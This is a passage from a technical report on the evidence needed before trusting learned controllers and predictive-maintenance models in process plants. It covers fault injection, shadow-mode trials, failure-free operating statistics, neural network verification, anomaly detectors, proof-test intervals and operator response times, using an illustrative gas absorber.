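Which controller performs better can depend on the test task. On the simulated distillation column described earlier, Rosenthal found that the language model without a safety gate reached unusual purity targets with at most 36 per cent of the accumulated error of linear MPC. When it had to hold the column steady against disturbances, its error was about ten times that of MPC. A supplier could report only the first result without saying anything false, although the second matters more for a vessel that spends most of its time in steady operation.

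### Fault injection

In fault injection, engineers corrupt inputs, delay signals or disable equipment and record what the policy does. For the absorber's policy, they could try the 48 single sensor faults counted in the hazard analysis and the 1,056 pairs of faults on different inputs. A simulator can run all of them at several levels and gas flows overnight.

A policy can pass every disturbance test and still handle sensor faults badly. Alhazmi's scenarios, for example, included no artificial sensor or valve faults. At the absorber, the most revealing test might be to freeze the level reading at 20 cubic metres and then stop the solvent pump. The policy may have learned to infer the pump trip from the flow reading, or it may keep draining the vessel until the SIS acts. The hazard analysis should include the result in either case.

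Engineers should repeat the tests of the most important faults on the real control hardware, connected to a simulated plant, because a computer model of the policy may leave out communication delays. The tests should include a crash of the policy's computer. If the control system holds the last valve position when the signal disappears, a valve that is 60 per cent open stays 60 per cent open. ISO/IEC says engineers can also alter individual weights in a neural network to imitate memory faults, though it reports that deep networks are not very vulnerable to these.

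### Why a good shadow record is not enough

In shadow mode, the policy receives live data and calculates valve positions, but the existing controller runs the plant. This is the first test with real sensors, and it is useful for finding problems in the connection between them and the policy. For example, a pressure reading that arrives in kilopascals instead of bar can make the calculated valve positions absurd within minutes.

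Shadow mode cannot show what happens when the policy's own actions determine its next inputs. Suppose the policy always opens the absorber's drain valve 1 percentage point wider than it should. In shadow mode the existing controller holds the level at 20 cubic metres, so the record shows a steady disagreement of 1 point, which looks like close agreement. If the policy ran the valve, the level would fall by 0.07 cubic metres a minute, triggering the alarm after just under two hours and the SIS after about four.

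The record can also make a good policy look bad. Suppose another policy is designed to hold the level at 18. In shadow mode its proposals have no effect and the level stays at 20, so the policy proposes a wider opening than the existing controller all day. In control, it would lower the level to 18 and then settle. The amount of agreement between the two is therefore a poor criterion for ending shadow mode, and a policy that always matched the existing controller would offer no benefit.

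The existing controller also determines which conditions appear in the record. If it keeps the level between 19 and 21, months of shadow operation provide no real data about the policy's behaviour at 13. Engineers can start a simulation from each recorded disagreement and let the policy run from there. This is worth doing, but it brings back the simulator's errors.

### From advice to full control

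The policy's decisions first affect the plant when operators carry out its advice, but the operators filter out the worst ones. If they accept 95 suggestions and reject five that look risky, the plant's records will contain 95 uneventful changes and no data on what the other five would have done. The rejected suggestions are better evidence of how the policy would behave with full control of the plant, so engineers should simulate each one and ask the operator why they rejected it.

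An operator following a learned controller's advice might enter a valve position every 10 minutes, whereas the controller itself could move the valve every 10 seconds. Fast oscillation may therefore not appear until the controller has direct control. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that highly effective controllers trained by reinforcement learning may still be unstable.

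Instability can be hard to notice at first. If each swing in the absorber's level is 10 per cent larger than the last, a 0.1 cubic metre swing will grow to 1 cubic metre after about 24 more. During limited control, engineers should check that swings are within limits and whether they are growing. They can also make a small deliberate change, such as increasing solvent flow by 5 per cent, and compare the response with the simulator's prediction.

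Under limited control, the controller might operate one valve within a narrow clamp, only on the day shift and not during startups. It is better to set the length of this stage by events than by days, because a 35-day run has a 91 per cent chance of missing a disturbance that occurs at random about once a year. For the absorber, the plant could require ten large changes in gas flow, three pump changeovers and a planned handover to the conventional controller before it relaxes the limits. Each relaxation creates new conditions, so a good record with the valve clamped at 50 per cent is weak evidence of how the controller will perform with a limit of 80 per cent.

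### What failure-free operation proves

As with an empty incident record, the chance of no dangerous failures in T hours is exp(−λT) for a constant rate of λ per hour. It falls to 5 per cent at

λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a record without failures would be less than 5 per cent.

After the 35-day (840-hour) trial at Yokkaichi, the bound is 0.0036 failures an hour, or about 31 a year. The controller may be far better than that, but the trial was too short to show it. To show a rate below 0.00001 per hour, the best that IEC 61511 allows for an ordinary control system, a plant would need 300,000 failure-free hours, or about 34 years. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 54 years.

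For a component that acts only on demand, the test counts demands instead of hours. If the probability of failure is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting p to 0.01 and the result to 5 per cent gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1, so the test needs 299 demands without a failure:

| Claim, with 95 per cent confidence | Failure-free evidence needed |
|---|---|
| At most 1 dangerous failure a year | 3 years |
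| At most 0.1 a year | 30 years |
| PFD of at most 0.1 | 29 demands |
| PFD of at most 0.01 | 299 demands |
| PFD of at most 0.001 | 2,995 demands |

An operator could achieve the first row through operation, given enough time, and that row matches the rate assumed for the learned controller in the hazard analysis. Most of the other rows are not achievable through operation alone, because 299 demands would take about three centuries at one demand a year.

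These numbers hold only if the policy does not change during the test, the test conditions represent future ones, somebody recognises every failure, and the demands are independent. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, so replaying one pump trip 299 times counts as one test. The tests need to vary as real demands do, with different gas flows, levels and sensor errors.

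#### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian calculation combines the test record with a prior, which describes what the engineers believed before the test. A convenient prior for λ, with density b·exp(−bλ), has the same effect as b hours of earlier failure-free operation. After T more hours without a failure, the upper bound becomes 3/(b + T).

Suppose one engineer chooses b = 10,000 hours and another chooses 300,000. Before a 35-day trial, their bounds are 2.6 and 0.09 failures a year. The trial hardly changes these bounds, lowering the first to 2.4 and leaving the second at about 0.09, so the second engineer meets the IEC limit almost entirely by assumption. Experience with the same policy on a very similar plant could justify a strong prior, but the good record of PID controllers could not, because the learned policy replaces their logic.

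#### Pooling plants

Thirty-four plants could together collect 34 years of operating experience in one year if they run the same policy under similar conditions. If each plant's policy was trained on a simulator of that plant, the pooled figure describes only the average of 34 different controllers. A policy that fails three times a year on average still has a 5 per cent chance of a year without failures, so its fault could go unnoticed in the pooled figure. If the plants all run the same policy, they may share a fault that appears only in a condition none of them met that year.

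#### Faster simulation

A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than the plant can complete 300,000 simulated hours in less than two weeks. The result bounds the rate of only those failures that the simulator can reproduce. Suppose the real failure rate is λ₁ + λ₂, where λ₁ is the rate from causes the simulator includes and λ₂ is the rate from causes it omits, such as foam or a mislabelled sensor. Longer simulation reduces the uncertainty about λ₁ but not about λ₂.

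Simulation is more useful for making rare events common. Suppose engineers simulate 1,000 varied pump trips and the policy drains the absorber in 20 of them. If the real pump trips once in ten years, this cause contributes 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 dangerous failures a year. The plant would have needed many lifetimes to measure that directly. The estimate still relies on the assumed frequency of pump trips and on a list of disturbances that may be incomplete. (The figures in these three examples are illustrative.)

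### What neural network verification can prove

Testing tries individual cases, whereas formal verification can cover every input in a chosen range. For a network on its own, engineers might try to prove that the valve output is below 43 per cent whenever the level is below 12 cubic metres, for every combination of the other inputs. Verification software proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

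Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, compared tools for verifying neural networks and described the task as still an open problem. The competition gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one, so giving no answer was better than guessing. The organisers often did not know the right answer. A plant operator who relies on such a proof could reasonably ask for a second tool to confirm it.

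The property about the valve does not prove that the absorber keeps its liquid. That requires a model of the plant as well. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe tools that analyse systems of the form

dx/dt = f(x, u)

where x is the plant's state, f is an equation for the process and u is the output of the network. Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states and calculates a larger set that is certain to contain every state the system can reach next. It repeats this step by step. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe for that period, provided that f is correct.

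Suppose the absorber starts with between 19 and 21 cubic metres, 3 cubic metres flow in each minute, and analysis of the network shows that the outflow must be between 2.8 and 3.3 cubic metres per minute. After one minute, the level is between 18.7 and 21.2 cubic metres. If the outflow range stays the same, the calculated level after an hour ranges from 1 to 33. The lower end is below the trip at 3 cubic metres, so the proof fails even if the real controller would have kept the level near 20.

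The calculation is too pessimistic because it allows the policy to choose the highest outflow every minute, even when the level is low. Better tools track how the outflow depends on the level, or split the starting range into smaller pieces. Both reduce the overestimate but take more computing time.

The benchmarks show how far this is from a gas plant. In the 2026 competition, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, applied four tools to 12 problems. These include:

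| Problem | Network | Period to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 seconds |
| Steering a vehicle to a target | 1 layer of 500 neurons | 10 seconds |
| Turning a rigid body | 3 layers of 64 neurons | 3 seconds |

The starting conditions are also narrow. For example, Sasaki and colleagues start the car at a speed between 30 and 30.2, with the car in front braking in a specified way. The car's controller acts 50 times in the five seconds covered. If the absorber's policy acts every 10 seconds, it takes 360 steps an hour, and Alhazmi's trips took 11 to 22 hours to develop.

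Network size may not be the main obstacle, since a policy with 12 inputs and two outputs could be as small as these networks. Writing an equation that describes a real absorber, including foam, worn valves and stuck sensors, is probably harder. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists both scalability and correct, useful models of the learning environment as current challenges for reinforcement learning. Timing assumptions also matter, as Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that one tool got different results on two of the 12 benchmarks because it treated the network as acting continuously instead of at intervals.

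These tools are also designed for neural networks. The FKDPP policies at Yokkaichi and Fadhili use kernels, so somebody would have to adapt the analysis. A realistic goal for the absorber would be to prove a few simple properties of the policy, such as that it never opens the valve further when the level is low, and test for the rest.

### Testing the detector for unfamiliar inputs

This evidence applies only to conditions like those tested. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, calls it critical to use a system only in the environments and contexts for which it has been validated. The plant therefore depends on its detector to recognize unfamiliar inputs, and that detector needs testing too.

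An out-of-distribution detector can fail in two ways. If it misses a change, the policy stays in control under conditions where nobody has tested it. A false alarm causes an unnecessary handover or shutdown, and operators learn to ignore a detector that gives frequent false alarms, as *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without the corresponding false alarm rate.

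If two readings follow a normal distribution, for example, the Mahalanobis distance of familiar data exceeds d with probability exp(−d²/2), so a threshold of 3.7 gives a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Plant readings rarely follow a normal distribution, so engineers should set the threshold by counting alarms on recorded data and check it again in shadow mode.

If the detector checks the absorber every minute, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent produces about 526 false alarms a year. If unfamiliar conditions set the detector off ten times a year, about 98 per cent of its alarms are false. This many false alarms is tolerable only if an alarm leads to a handover instead of a shutdown.

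Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors at the same false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, using disturbances designed to imitate deliberate attacks. On a simulated chemical process, at the second of four severity levels, classical detectors had perfect detection scores on six of seven disturbances, while neural networks scored 0.89 or better on two. On data from a real sodium test facility, detection fell unevenly, and the neural networks did worst. The simulated and real processes were different, so the drop does not measure simulator error alone, but it is still a good reason to distrust a detection rate that comes only from a simulator.

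Some misses are likely to remain because, according to a National Academies report, a trained detector learns to represent the features that varied in its training data and may fail to detect a change in something that never varied. If the absorber always used the same solvent during training, a detector might miss the effects of a new one. Errors in a learned detector could themselves threaten safety, according to the same report.

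A fair test therefore includes types of disturbance that the detector's developers have never seen. The 2026 study of reinforcement learning recommends keeping back whole families of anomalies, because developers can otherwise tune a detector to the published examples. The study proposed comparing how likely each change in a system was with how likely the reverse change would be, but this gave no additional benefit, and a version that used only the forward direction raised the alarm sooner. The delay matters as much as the detection rate. If the absorber is losing 4 cubic metres a minute, a detector that needs three minutes to recognise the problem raises its alarm after the level has fallen from 20 cubic metres to 8, which is already below the ordinary low-level alarm.

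## Predictive maintenance and longer test intervals

Some machine learning components estimate the condition of valves, pumps and compressors and advise the maintenance department on what to repair and when, but do not control the process. Markussen and colleagues still class such systems as safety-related, because wrong information can lead to a wrong decision and then to an accident.

Markussen and colleagues give the example of an offshore drilling rig. Sensors record vibration, temperature and pressure on the drilling equipment, and a model trained on past maintenance reports and failures looks for developing faults and suggests when to do maintenance. The expected benefits are fewer accidents, less downtime and lower costs. The challenges include missed failures and false alarms, which they consider particularly critical if the system also sets the maintenance intervals. The example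 describes a possible system and contains no field results.

A model does the most harm when it classifies faulty or worn equipment as healthy. Suppose a plant normally overhauls the absorber's shutdown valve every five years, but waits eight because a model detects no problem. If wear doubles the valve's failure rate in the extra years, its PFD doubles too, even though technicians test it as often as before. If late maintenance makes ordinary equipment such as the solvent pump trip every five years instead of every ten, the SIS has to respond to those trips twice as often. Using the model to justify testing the valve less often can also weaken protection, because a failure stays hidden for longer.

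### How the models work

Anomaly detectors learn the normal sensor readings of healthy equipment. One common type, the autoencoder, is a neural network that compresses a set of readings x and then reconstructs them as x̂. Engineers train it on data from healthy equipment and set an alarm to go off when the error ‖x − x̂‖² exceeds a threshold. A worn bearing in a pump or compressor produces combinations of vibration and temperature that the network reconstructs badly.

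*On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026) describes the use of another type, an isolation forest, on a rotary valve in a dairy plant. The program splits the vibration data at random and flags points that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. Along one axis of vibration, it flagged 249 points for a worn-out valve and six for its replacement. A rotary valve moves in normal use, but a shutdown valve may stand open for a year, which leaves a vibration sensor little to measure.

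Remaining-life models extend a measured trend to a limit. Suppose a shutdown valve has to close within 20 seconds, and took 14, 14.5 and 15 seconds in its last three yearly tests. A straight line through these times reaches the limit in ten years. If the true trend is 0.8 seconds a year, the valve has only about six years left. A spring that breaks suddenly may show no trend beforehand.

A model can also estimate the probability of at least one failure within a chosen period, such as the next 30 days. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (Benamirouche, Ziou and Fass, 2026) says that a short period can make the predictions unstable, while a long one makes them less useful for planning.

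### Why failure examples are scarce

Shutdown valves rarely fail. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) covers 1,846 shutdown valves at ten facilities, mostly in Norway, from 2006 to 2019. It lists 248 dangerous undetected failures, or about one for every 42 years of valve service. At that rate, a plant with 40 such valves would find about one a year.

The handbook estimates that the valve does not close in 45 per cent of dangerous failures, closes too slowly in 40 per cent and leaks when closed in 15 per cent. The plant with 40 valves would therefore get one example of leakage every six or seven years. Adding examples from other plants helps, but failure rates at individual facilities ranged from 1.1 to 6.9 per million hours, so conditions evidently differ.

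Somebody also has to label the examples. For the handbook, equipment experts and operating staff classified some 30,000 maintenance notifications and work orders by hand. Engineers can train an anomaly detector on data from healthy equipment alone, but they still need examples of failures to measure how many it misses. Benamirouche and colleagues, for instance, tested their model on 27 simulated refrigerators.

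### Missed failures and false alarms

Four studies report both kinds of error. *Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Early Identification of Drill Jamming* (2026) covers worn drills, and *LSTM VS. Feed-Forward Autoencoders for Unsupervised Fault Detection in Hydraulic Pumps* (2026) covers pumps. *Triplet Feature Fusion for Equipment Anomaly Prediction* (2026) tests predictions up to 90 days ahead, and *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) uses a simulated oilfield.

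| Equipment | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Drills | 17 of 17 | In 8 of 17 healthy phases |
| Hydraulic pumps | All but a handful of thousands of fault samples | About 5% of healthy samples |
| Equipment, 30 days ahead | 726 of 784 | 6 in 7,961 normal samples |
| Simulated oilfield | 91% of faults | About one every 37 days |

The drill detector's perfect score comes from only 17 drills, so its true detection rate could be as low as 84 per cent (the 95 per cent lower bound). Its designers set a cautious threshold because they judged that checking a healthy drill carries no risk. But at a gas plant, checking a healthy shutdown valve may mean bypassing a safety function, and the technician may leave the valve in worse condition.

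The 30-day predictor has the opposite bias. It missed 58 anomalies and raised only six false alarms, which is desirable according to the study because needless maintenance visits are expensive. That is reasonable for equipment whose failure only costs money, but for a shutdown valve, each miss leaves the plant with a hidden failure until the next test or demand.

In the pump study, about 93 per cent of alerts were genuine and the false alarm rate was 5 per cent, which implies that roughly 40 per cent of the test samples were faults. If only one sample in 1,000 were a fault, about 2 per cent of the same detector's alerts would be genuine. Many of the study's false alarms came when a pump ran in conditions that were rare in the training data.

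In the simulated oilfield, half of the detected faults took longer than 7.3 hours to raise an alarm, and one in ten took longer than 28.7 hours. The program also classified the likely cause of each alarm. Acting on these classifications cost about twice as much as escalating every alarm, because the program initially misclassified 58 per cent of cyberattacks as faults or weather effects. A plant should therefore be cautious about letting a model dismiss alarms.

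Studies also define success differently. *M²AD* (2025) tested a detector on Amazon's equipment and reports lower scores when the alarm had to come at least a day before the work order than when any alarm within a seven-day window counted. Ziani, Hassall and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence in process safety and risk management*, describe predictive maintenance software as "more than 85% effective" at predicting equipment failure. An assessor would need to know how many failures that software misses, how early it warns and how often its warnings are wrong.

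### How the test interval affects the PFD

Suppose a valve has dangerous undetected failures at a constant rate of λ per hour, and a test every T hours finds all of them. The chance that the valve has failed by time t after a test is 1 − exp(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. It rises in almost a straight line from 0 just after one test to λT just before the next. The PFD is the average over the interval:

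PFD ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

The formula assumes that repairs take little time compared with T. For an illustrative valve with a λ of 0.000002 per hour, or one failure in 57 years, yearly tests give 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0088, which is in the SIL 2 band. Tests every three years give 0.026, which is in SIL 1. The valve fails just as often, but each failure stays hidden for an average of 18 months instead of six.

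If a monitor promptly catches a fraction c of these failures, the PFD becomes (1 − c)λT/2. The monitor has to catch two thirds to make up for the longer interval:

| Full test | Share caught by the monitor | PFD of the valve | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | No monitor | 0.0088 | SIL 2 |
| Every 3 years | No monitor | 0.026 | SIL 1 |
| Every 3 years | 49% | 0.013 | SIL 1 |
| Every 3 years | 67% | 0.0088 | SIL 2 |
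| Every 3 years | 80% | 0.0053 | SIL 2 |

Suppose the monitor caught eight out of ten failures in trials. That looks like 80 per cent, but a worse monitor could have been lucky. If the true share is p, the chance of catching at least eight is

45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.49, so the 95 per cent lower bound on the monitor's coverage is only 49 per cent. At that coverage the PFD is about 0.013, so the valve no longer meets SIL 2. To support a claim of two-thirds coverage at the same success rate, the monitor would have to catch 32 of 40 failures.

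The SIL applies to the whole safety function, which leaves even less room. The sensor and controller from the earlier example add 0.0011, bringing the total for yearly tests to 0.0099. Suppose the plant moves to three-yearly valve tests and the monitor catches exactly two thirds of the failures. If every repair takes 72 hours, the repair time adds about 0.0001 and the function just stays within SIL 2, but if repairs take a week, the function falls outside it. Nobody knows a failure rate precisely enough for that difference to mean much, so a design this close to the limit has no margin for an unproven monitor.

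### What counts as a diagnostic

Diagnostic coverage is the fraction of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect while the equipment is in service:

DC = λ(detected) / [λ(detected) + λ(undetected)]

Ottermo and colleagues estimate diagnostic coverage for shutdown valves at 5 per cent, so a supplier that claims two thirds is claiming far more than ordinary valve diagnostics achieve.

A plant can claim credit for detecting a fault only if it acts on the fault quickly. According to Chemical Processing's *Safety Instrumented Systems*, procedures must set a deadline, typically 24 to 72 hours, for taking the faulty device out of service, repairing it and returning it to service. A monitor that checks continuously and triggers a repair within that time could plausibly qualify as a diagnostic, but a monthly list of suspect valves for the maintenance planners would be too infrequent to qualify.

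The same reasoning applies to partial-stroke tests, in which a valve closes partway and reopens without stopping production. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* treats a quarterly partial stroke as a proof test because quarterly testing does not find and correct failures within the short repair time the calculation assumes.

The evidence for the coverage figure also has to apply to the valve in question. Ottermo and colleagues point out that the second edition of IEC 61511 requires reliability data to be credible, traceable and based on field experience with similar devices in a similar environment. A detection rate from drills or dairy valves would not meet that requirement for a shutdown valve in sour gas.

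### Why full-stroke tests are still necessary

In HSE's illustrative example, a valve has 0.016 dangerous failures a year and the plant shuts down for a full test every four years, which gives a PFD of 0.032. Adding quarterly partial-stroke tests reduces the PFD to 0.015. But these tests cannot reveal a valve that fails to close completely, or various unknown failures. Those failures alone contribute 0.014, so even hourly partial strokes could not reduce the PFD below that figure.

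A monitor has a similar floor. While a valve is open, nobody can measure whether it will leak when closed. The experiments in *Condition Monitoring of Safety Critical Valves*, a thesis from NTNU, detected leakage through a damaged valve, but the valve was closed at the time. If 15 per cent of failures are leaks, a monitor that catches every other failure still leaves a PFD of 0.0039 with three-yearly tests and 0.013 with ten-yearly ones. (Where a small leak is harmless, engineers can leave leakage out of the calculation.)

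If the monitor detected no leaks, it would have to catch 78 per cent of the valves that stick or close slowly to reach two thirds overall. If it caught all the stuck valves and none of the slow ones, it would reach only 45 per cent.

A real trip or shutdown moves the valve all the way, but Chemical Processing says that normal actuation does not count as a proof test, although it has diagnostic value. A log entry recording that the valve closed does not by itself show whether it leaked.

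### The case for fewer tests

Testing less often also has safety benefits. *Reliability modeling subsea SIS partial testing subject to delayed restoration* warns that full tests put heavy stress on shutdown valves, and that interrupting normal operation more often may raise the overall risk. Tests can also leave equipment disabled, as most likely happened to the relief valve at Freeport LNG. Fewer tests and inspections also mean fewer people beside pressurised equipment.

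*Expansion of the Condition Monitoring Strategy for ESD and PSD valves* (2019), a master's thesis on Equinor's Johan Sverdrup oilfield, describes valve tests that typically take place every 12 months. It estimates that each hour of maintenance avoided could save $1.31 million. It matches likely kinds of valve damage with suitable sensors and concludes that monitoring could detect most failures, though this was an analysis and not a field trial.

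A plant can benefit from earlier repairs without changing its test schedule. If the monitor promptly catches half of the example valve's failures and yearly tests continue, the PFD falls from 0.0088 to 0.0044. The plant does not have to prove that the monitor catches half of them, because its safety calculation can still use 0.0088. This holds only if nobody postpones other work because of the monitor and false alarms do not lead to damaging repairs.

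### Validating a monitor and lengthening the interval

The yearly tests can also be used to check the monitor's accuracy. Engineers record the monitor's rating of each valve before the test and compare it with what the technicians find. They withhold the rating from the technicians, who might test a valve less carefully if they knew it was rated healthy. If the monitor raises an alarm between tests, the crew should record the valve's condition before repairing it, or nobody will know whether the alarm was correct.

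At one plant with 40 of the illustrative valves, yearly tests would find 0.7 failures a year, so collecting 40 failures would take about 57 years. A company that pooled the results from 2,000 similar valves, with similar sensors and conditions, would find about 35 a year.

Engineers can create failures more quickly on spare valves by weakening the spring, adding friction, blocking the air exhaust or damaging the seat. The mix of faults should resemble the failures found in service, including slow closing and leakage, and the faults should vary in severity. The trials should also include healthy valves in unusual conditions, such as extreme cold, to measure false alarms.

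Unplanned shutdowns provide further evidence. A 2008 guideline from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, describes automatic reports that list which valves operated during a shutdown, and requires someone to investigate each reported failure. Engineers can compare these reports with the monitor's last assessment of each valve.

SINTEF's rules for lengthening a test interval use failures of the equipment itself, without any prediction from a model. The plant may consider doubling the interval if the observed failure rate is less than half the assumed rate and the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies below the assumed rate. For the illustrative valve, this would take about 131 valve-years without a failure, for example 44 valves over three years. The interval may never more than double and may not exceed 36 months, so a plant could go from one year to two but not to three. (SINTEF's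 *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) updates the 2008 version.)

The numbers alone are not enough, so SINTEF also asks whether the existing tests reveal every dangerous failure, whether the valve might start to wear out before the next test, and whether deposits could build up in a valve that stays open longer. If several valves share a cause of failure, such as sand, the plant should address that cause instead of adjusting the interval.

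Models can also change the test quality that the argument assumes. Kriescher (2025), in *An Examination of the Effectiveness of Proof Testing Regimes*, used fuzzy logic, which turns expert judgement into graded rules, to estimate how many valve failures a test reveals. The estimates differed from those of a conventional method by up to 3 per cent for full-stroke tests and 22 per cent for partial-stroke tests. Kriescher concluded that plants could extend partial tests from six months to a year and full tests from one year to two. By the formula above, doubling both intervals doubles the PFD if the failure rate and coverage stay the same. An assessor should therefore ask for test records that support the new coverage estimate, as well as evidence that it agrees with other experts' estimates.

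Changing the test interval also requires a new SIL calculation. exida's *Is it possible to extend proof test intervals* explains that the original calculation is based on a specific interval and test coverage. Missing an 18-month test date by two weeks has little effect, though the plant should record it, but a permanent extension changes the safety function's design.

Longer intervals also delay the discovery of the monitor's mistakes. If a plant tests all its valves together every two years, a fault that the monitor misses in every valve could stay hidden for most of that time. Testing half the valves each year keeps the two-year interval for each valve but provides new evidence annually. If those tests find more missed failures than the calculation allows, the plant can return all the valves to yearly testing.

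## Operators as a safeguard

Havtil says many companies rely on people to watch an AI system constantly and intervene if it fails, which it considers overconfident. Havtil's Elisabeth Lootz points to research showing that people struggle to monitor automated systems without losing situation awareness, their understanding of what the plant is doing and will do next. Their ability to intervene also declines over time. A safety case that counts on the operator therefore needs evidence that the operator can notice the problem, understand it and act in time.

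### Comparing the response with the time available

At the absorber, the low-level alarm sounds at 12 cubic metres and the SIS trips at 3. To count as a protection layer before the SIS, the operator has to stop the loss between those two levels. Suppose a typical response takes six minutes (all figures for the absorber are illustrative):

| Step | What the operator does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notices the alarm | 1 |
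| Diagnose | Compares the level with the flows and rules out a bad sensor | 3 |
| Decide | Chooses to override the learned controller | 1 |
| Act | Switches the drain valve to manual and closes it | 1 |

Some responses will take much longer than six minutes. Suppose half take longer than six minutes and about one in six takes longer than ten. With a common bell-shaped distribution for the logarithm of the time, the chance that a response takes longer than t minutes is

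1 − Φ(ln(t/6)/0.5)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For three rates of loss, this gives:

| Drain valve | Net loss, cubic metres a minute | Time from alarm to trip | Chance that the operator is too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly too far open | 0.5 | 18 minutes | 1% |
| At its 60 per cent limit | 1.2 | 7.5 minutes | 33% |
| Wide open | 4 | 2.25 minutes | 98% |

In the second row, the operator would be too late one time in three, even though the average response time of six minutes is less than the average of seven and a half minutes available. The operator needs 11.4 minutes to keep the chance of being late to one in 10. The plant could provide this by moving the alarm up to 16.7 cubic metres, which would cause more alarms, or by limiting the valve to 54 per cent. The tighter limit would still not help much if the solvent pump stopped.

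Diagnosis takes longest, and a learned controller can make it harder. An operator knows that a conventional level loop should close the valve as the level falls. If a learned controller opens it instead, the operator has to consider whether there is a good reason for it. At Yokkaichi, operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the controller. If a call like that took five minutes, the absorber's operator would respond too late 6 per cent of the time in the slowest case, and 96 per cent of the time with the valve at its 60 per cent limit.

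Operators with written authority to disconnect the controller without asking would not need to make the call. The plant could also train them to close the valve as soon as the alarm sounds and look for the cause afterwards. If this cut the typical response to three minutes, the operator would be too slow only 3 per cent of the time with the valve at its 60 per cent limit, but would still usually be too late with the valve wide open.

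### When there is no alarm

An alarm compares a measurement with a limit that somebody chose in advance. A learned controller in conditions outside its training still produces an ordinary output, such as "58 per cent open", and that number doesn't show that the controller is extrapolating. Unless a separate detector recognises the unfamiliar conditions, no alarm sounds until a measured quantity crosses its limit, and none sounds at all if nobody set an alarm on that quantity.

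The operator then has to recognise the problem from the plant's ordinary readings. Markussen and colleagues believe this usually requires a deep understanding of the process, which they consider far more valuable than knowing how the algorithm works. For example, comparing the absorber's level with its inflow and outflow can reveal a false reading, as it could have at Texas City. This check can fail if the flow and level readings pass through the same faulty software, because one fault may then mislead both the controller and the operator.

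A model's advice also needs an independent check, because if the operator follows bad advice, the control system will carry out the resulting command correctly and may raise no alarm. Markussen and colleagues suggest comparing the model's advice with the results of an advisory system that does not use AI.

An override needs separate hardware because the operator may need it most when the controller's computer has failed. Suppose one in five of the learned controller's dangerous failures is a computer fault that also disables the override button. If the operator responds correctly nine times out of ten, the chance that the intervention fails is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. The override then reduces the risk by a factor of about 3.6, compared with 10 if it had separate hardware. Engineers can test whether the override is separate by switching off the controller's computer and checking that the operator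 can still close the valve.

### Earning a tenfold credit

The tenfold limit that Markussen and colleagues report for human action means assuming that the person fails at least one time in 10. In a typical risk matrix, a tenfold reduction lowers the estimated likelihood of an accident by only one level, which may not be enough if the consequences are severe.

To justify crediting operators with even a tenfold reduction in risk, the plant should have an alarm that works independently of the learned controller, a response that operators have practised, enough time for them to carry it out, and a manageable number of alarms. If any of these is missing, the credit should be lower and may have to be zero.

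The number of alarms matters because it affects the time available. Suppose each alarm occupies the operator for one minute, and alarms arrive at random at an average rate of r per minute. If r is below 1, a new alarm waits on average

r / (2(1 − r)) minutes

before the operator gets to it. With one alarm every ten minutes the wait is about three seconds, but with eight it is two minutes. At ten or more, which is close to a common definition of an alarm flood, the queue keeps growing. If operators always take the most important alarm next, the low-level alarm has to wait only for the one they are already handling. That takes half a minute on average, even in a flood.

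A second alarm for the same operator does not reduce the risk by another factor of 10. If the operator misses 10% of alarms, and half of those misses happen because the operator is overloaded or away, the operator will probably miss the second alarm for the same reason in those cases. The chance of missing both is then about 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0525, so the two alarms together reduce the risk by a factor of 19 rather than 100.

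A plant can test its assumptions with unannounced exercises on a simulator. To support a claim of one failure in 10, it again needs 29 responses without a failure. The exercises should include different operators, night shifts and other alarms, because 29 repetitions by one well-prepared person would show little about the other operators. The plant's records can also show how long operators took to respond to past alarms. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) notes that plants log manual interventions but rarely analyse them.

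### Experiments in a simulated formaldehyde plant

Amazu and colleagues tested several kinds of operator support as part of the EU-funded Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems project. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed results from 87. The participants ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol.

Each participant faced three faults. In the simplest, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, so they had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor. Only a field operator on site could repair the fault, so the participant had to keep the reactor stable for the 18 minutes the repair took.

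The first group had no special support. The second had a system that prioritised the alarms, the third also had procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had all of this plus AI advice. The AI combined a probability model of the process with a reinforcement learning program. It warned of the fault early, described what might happen and gave a short procedure adapted to the situation.

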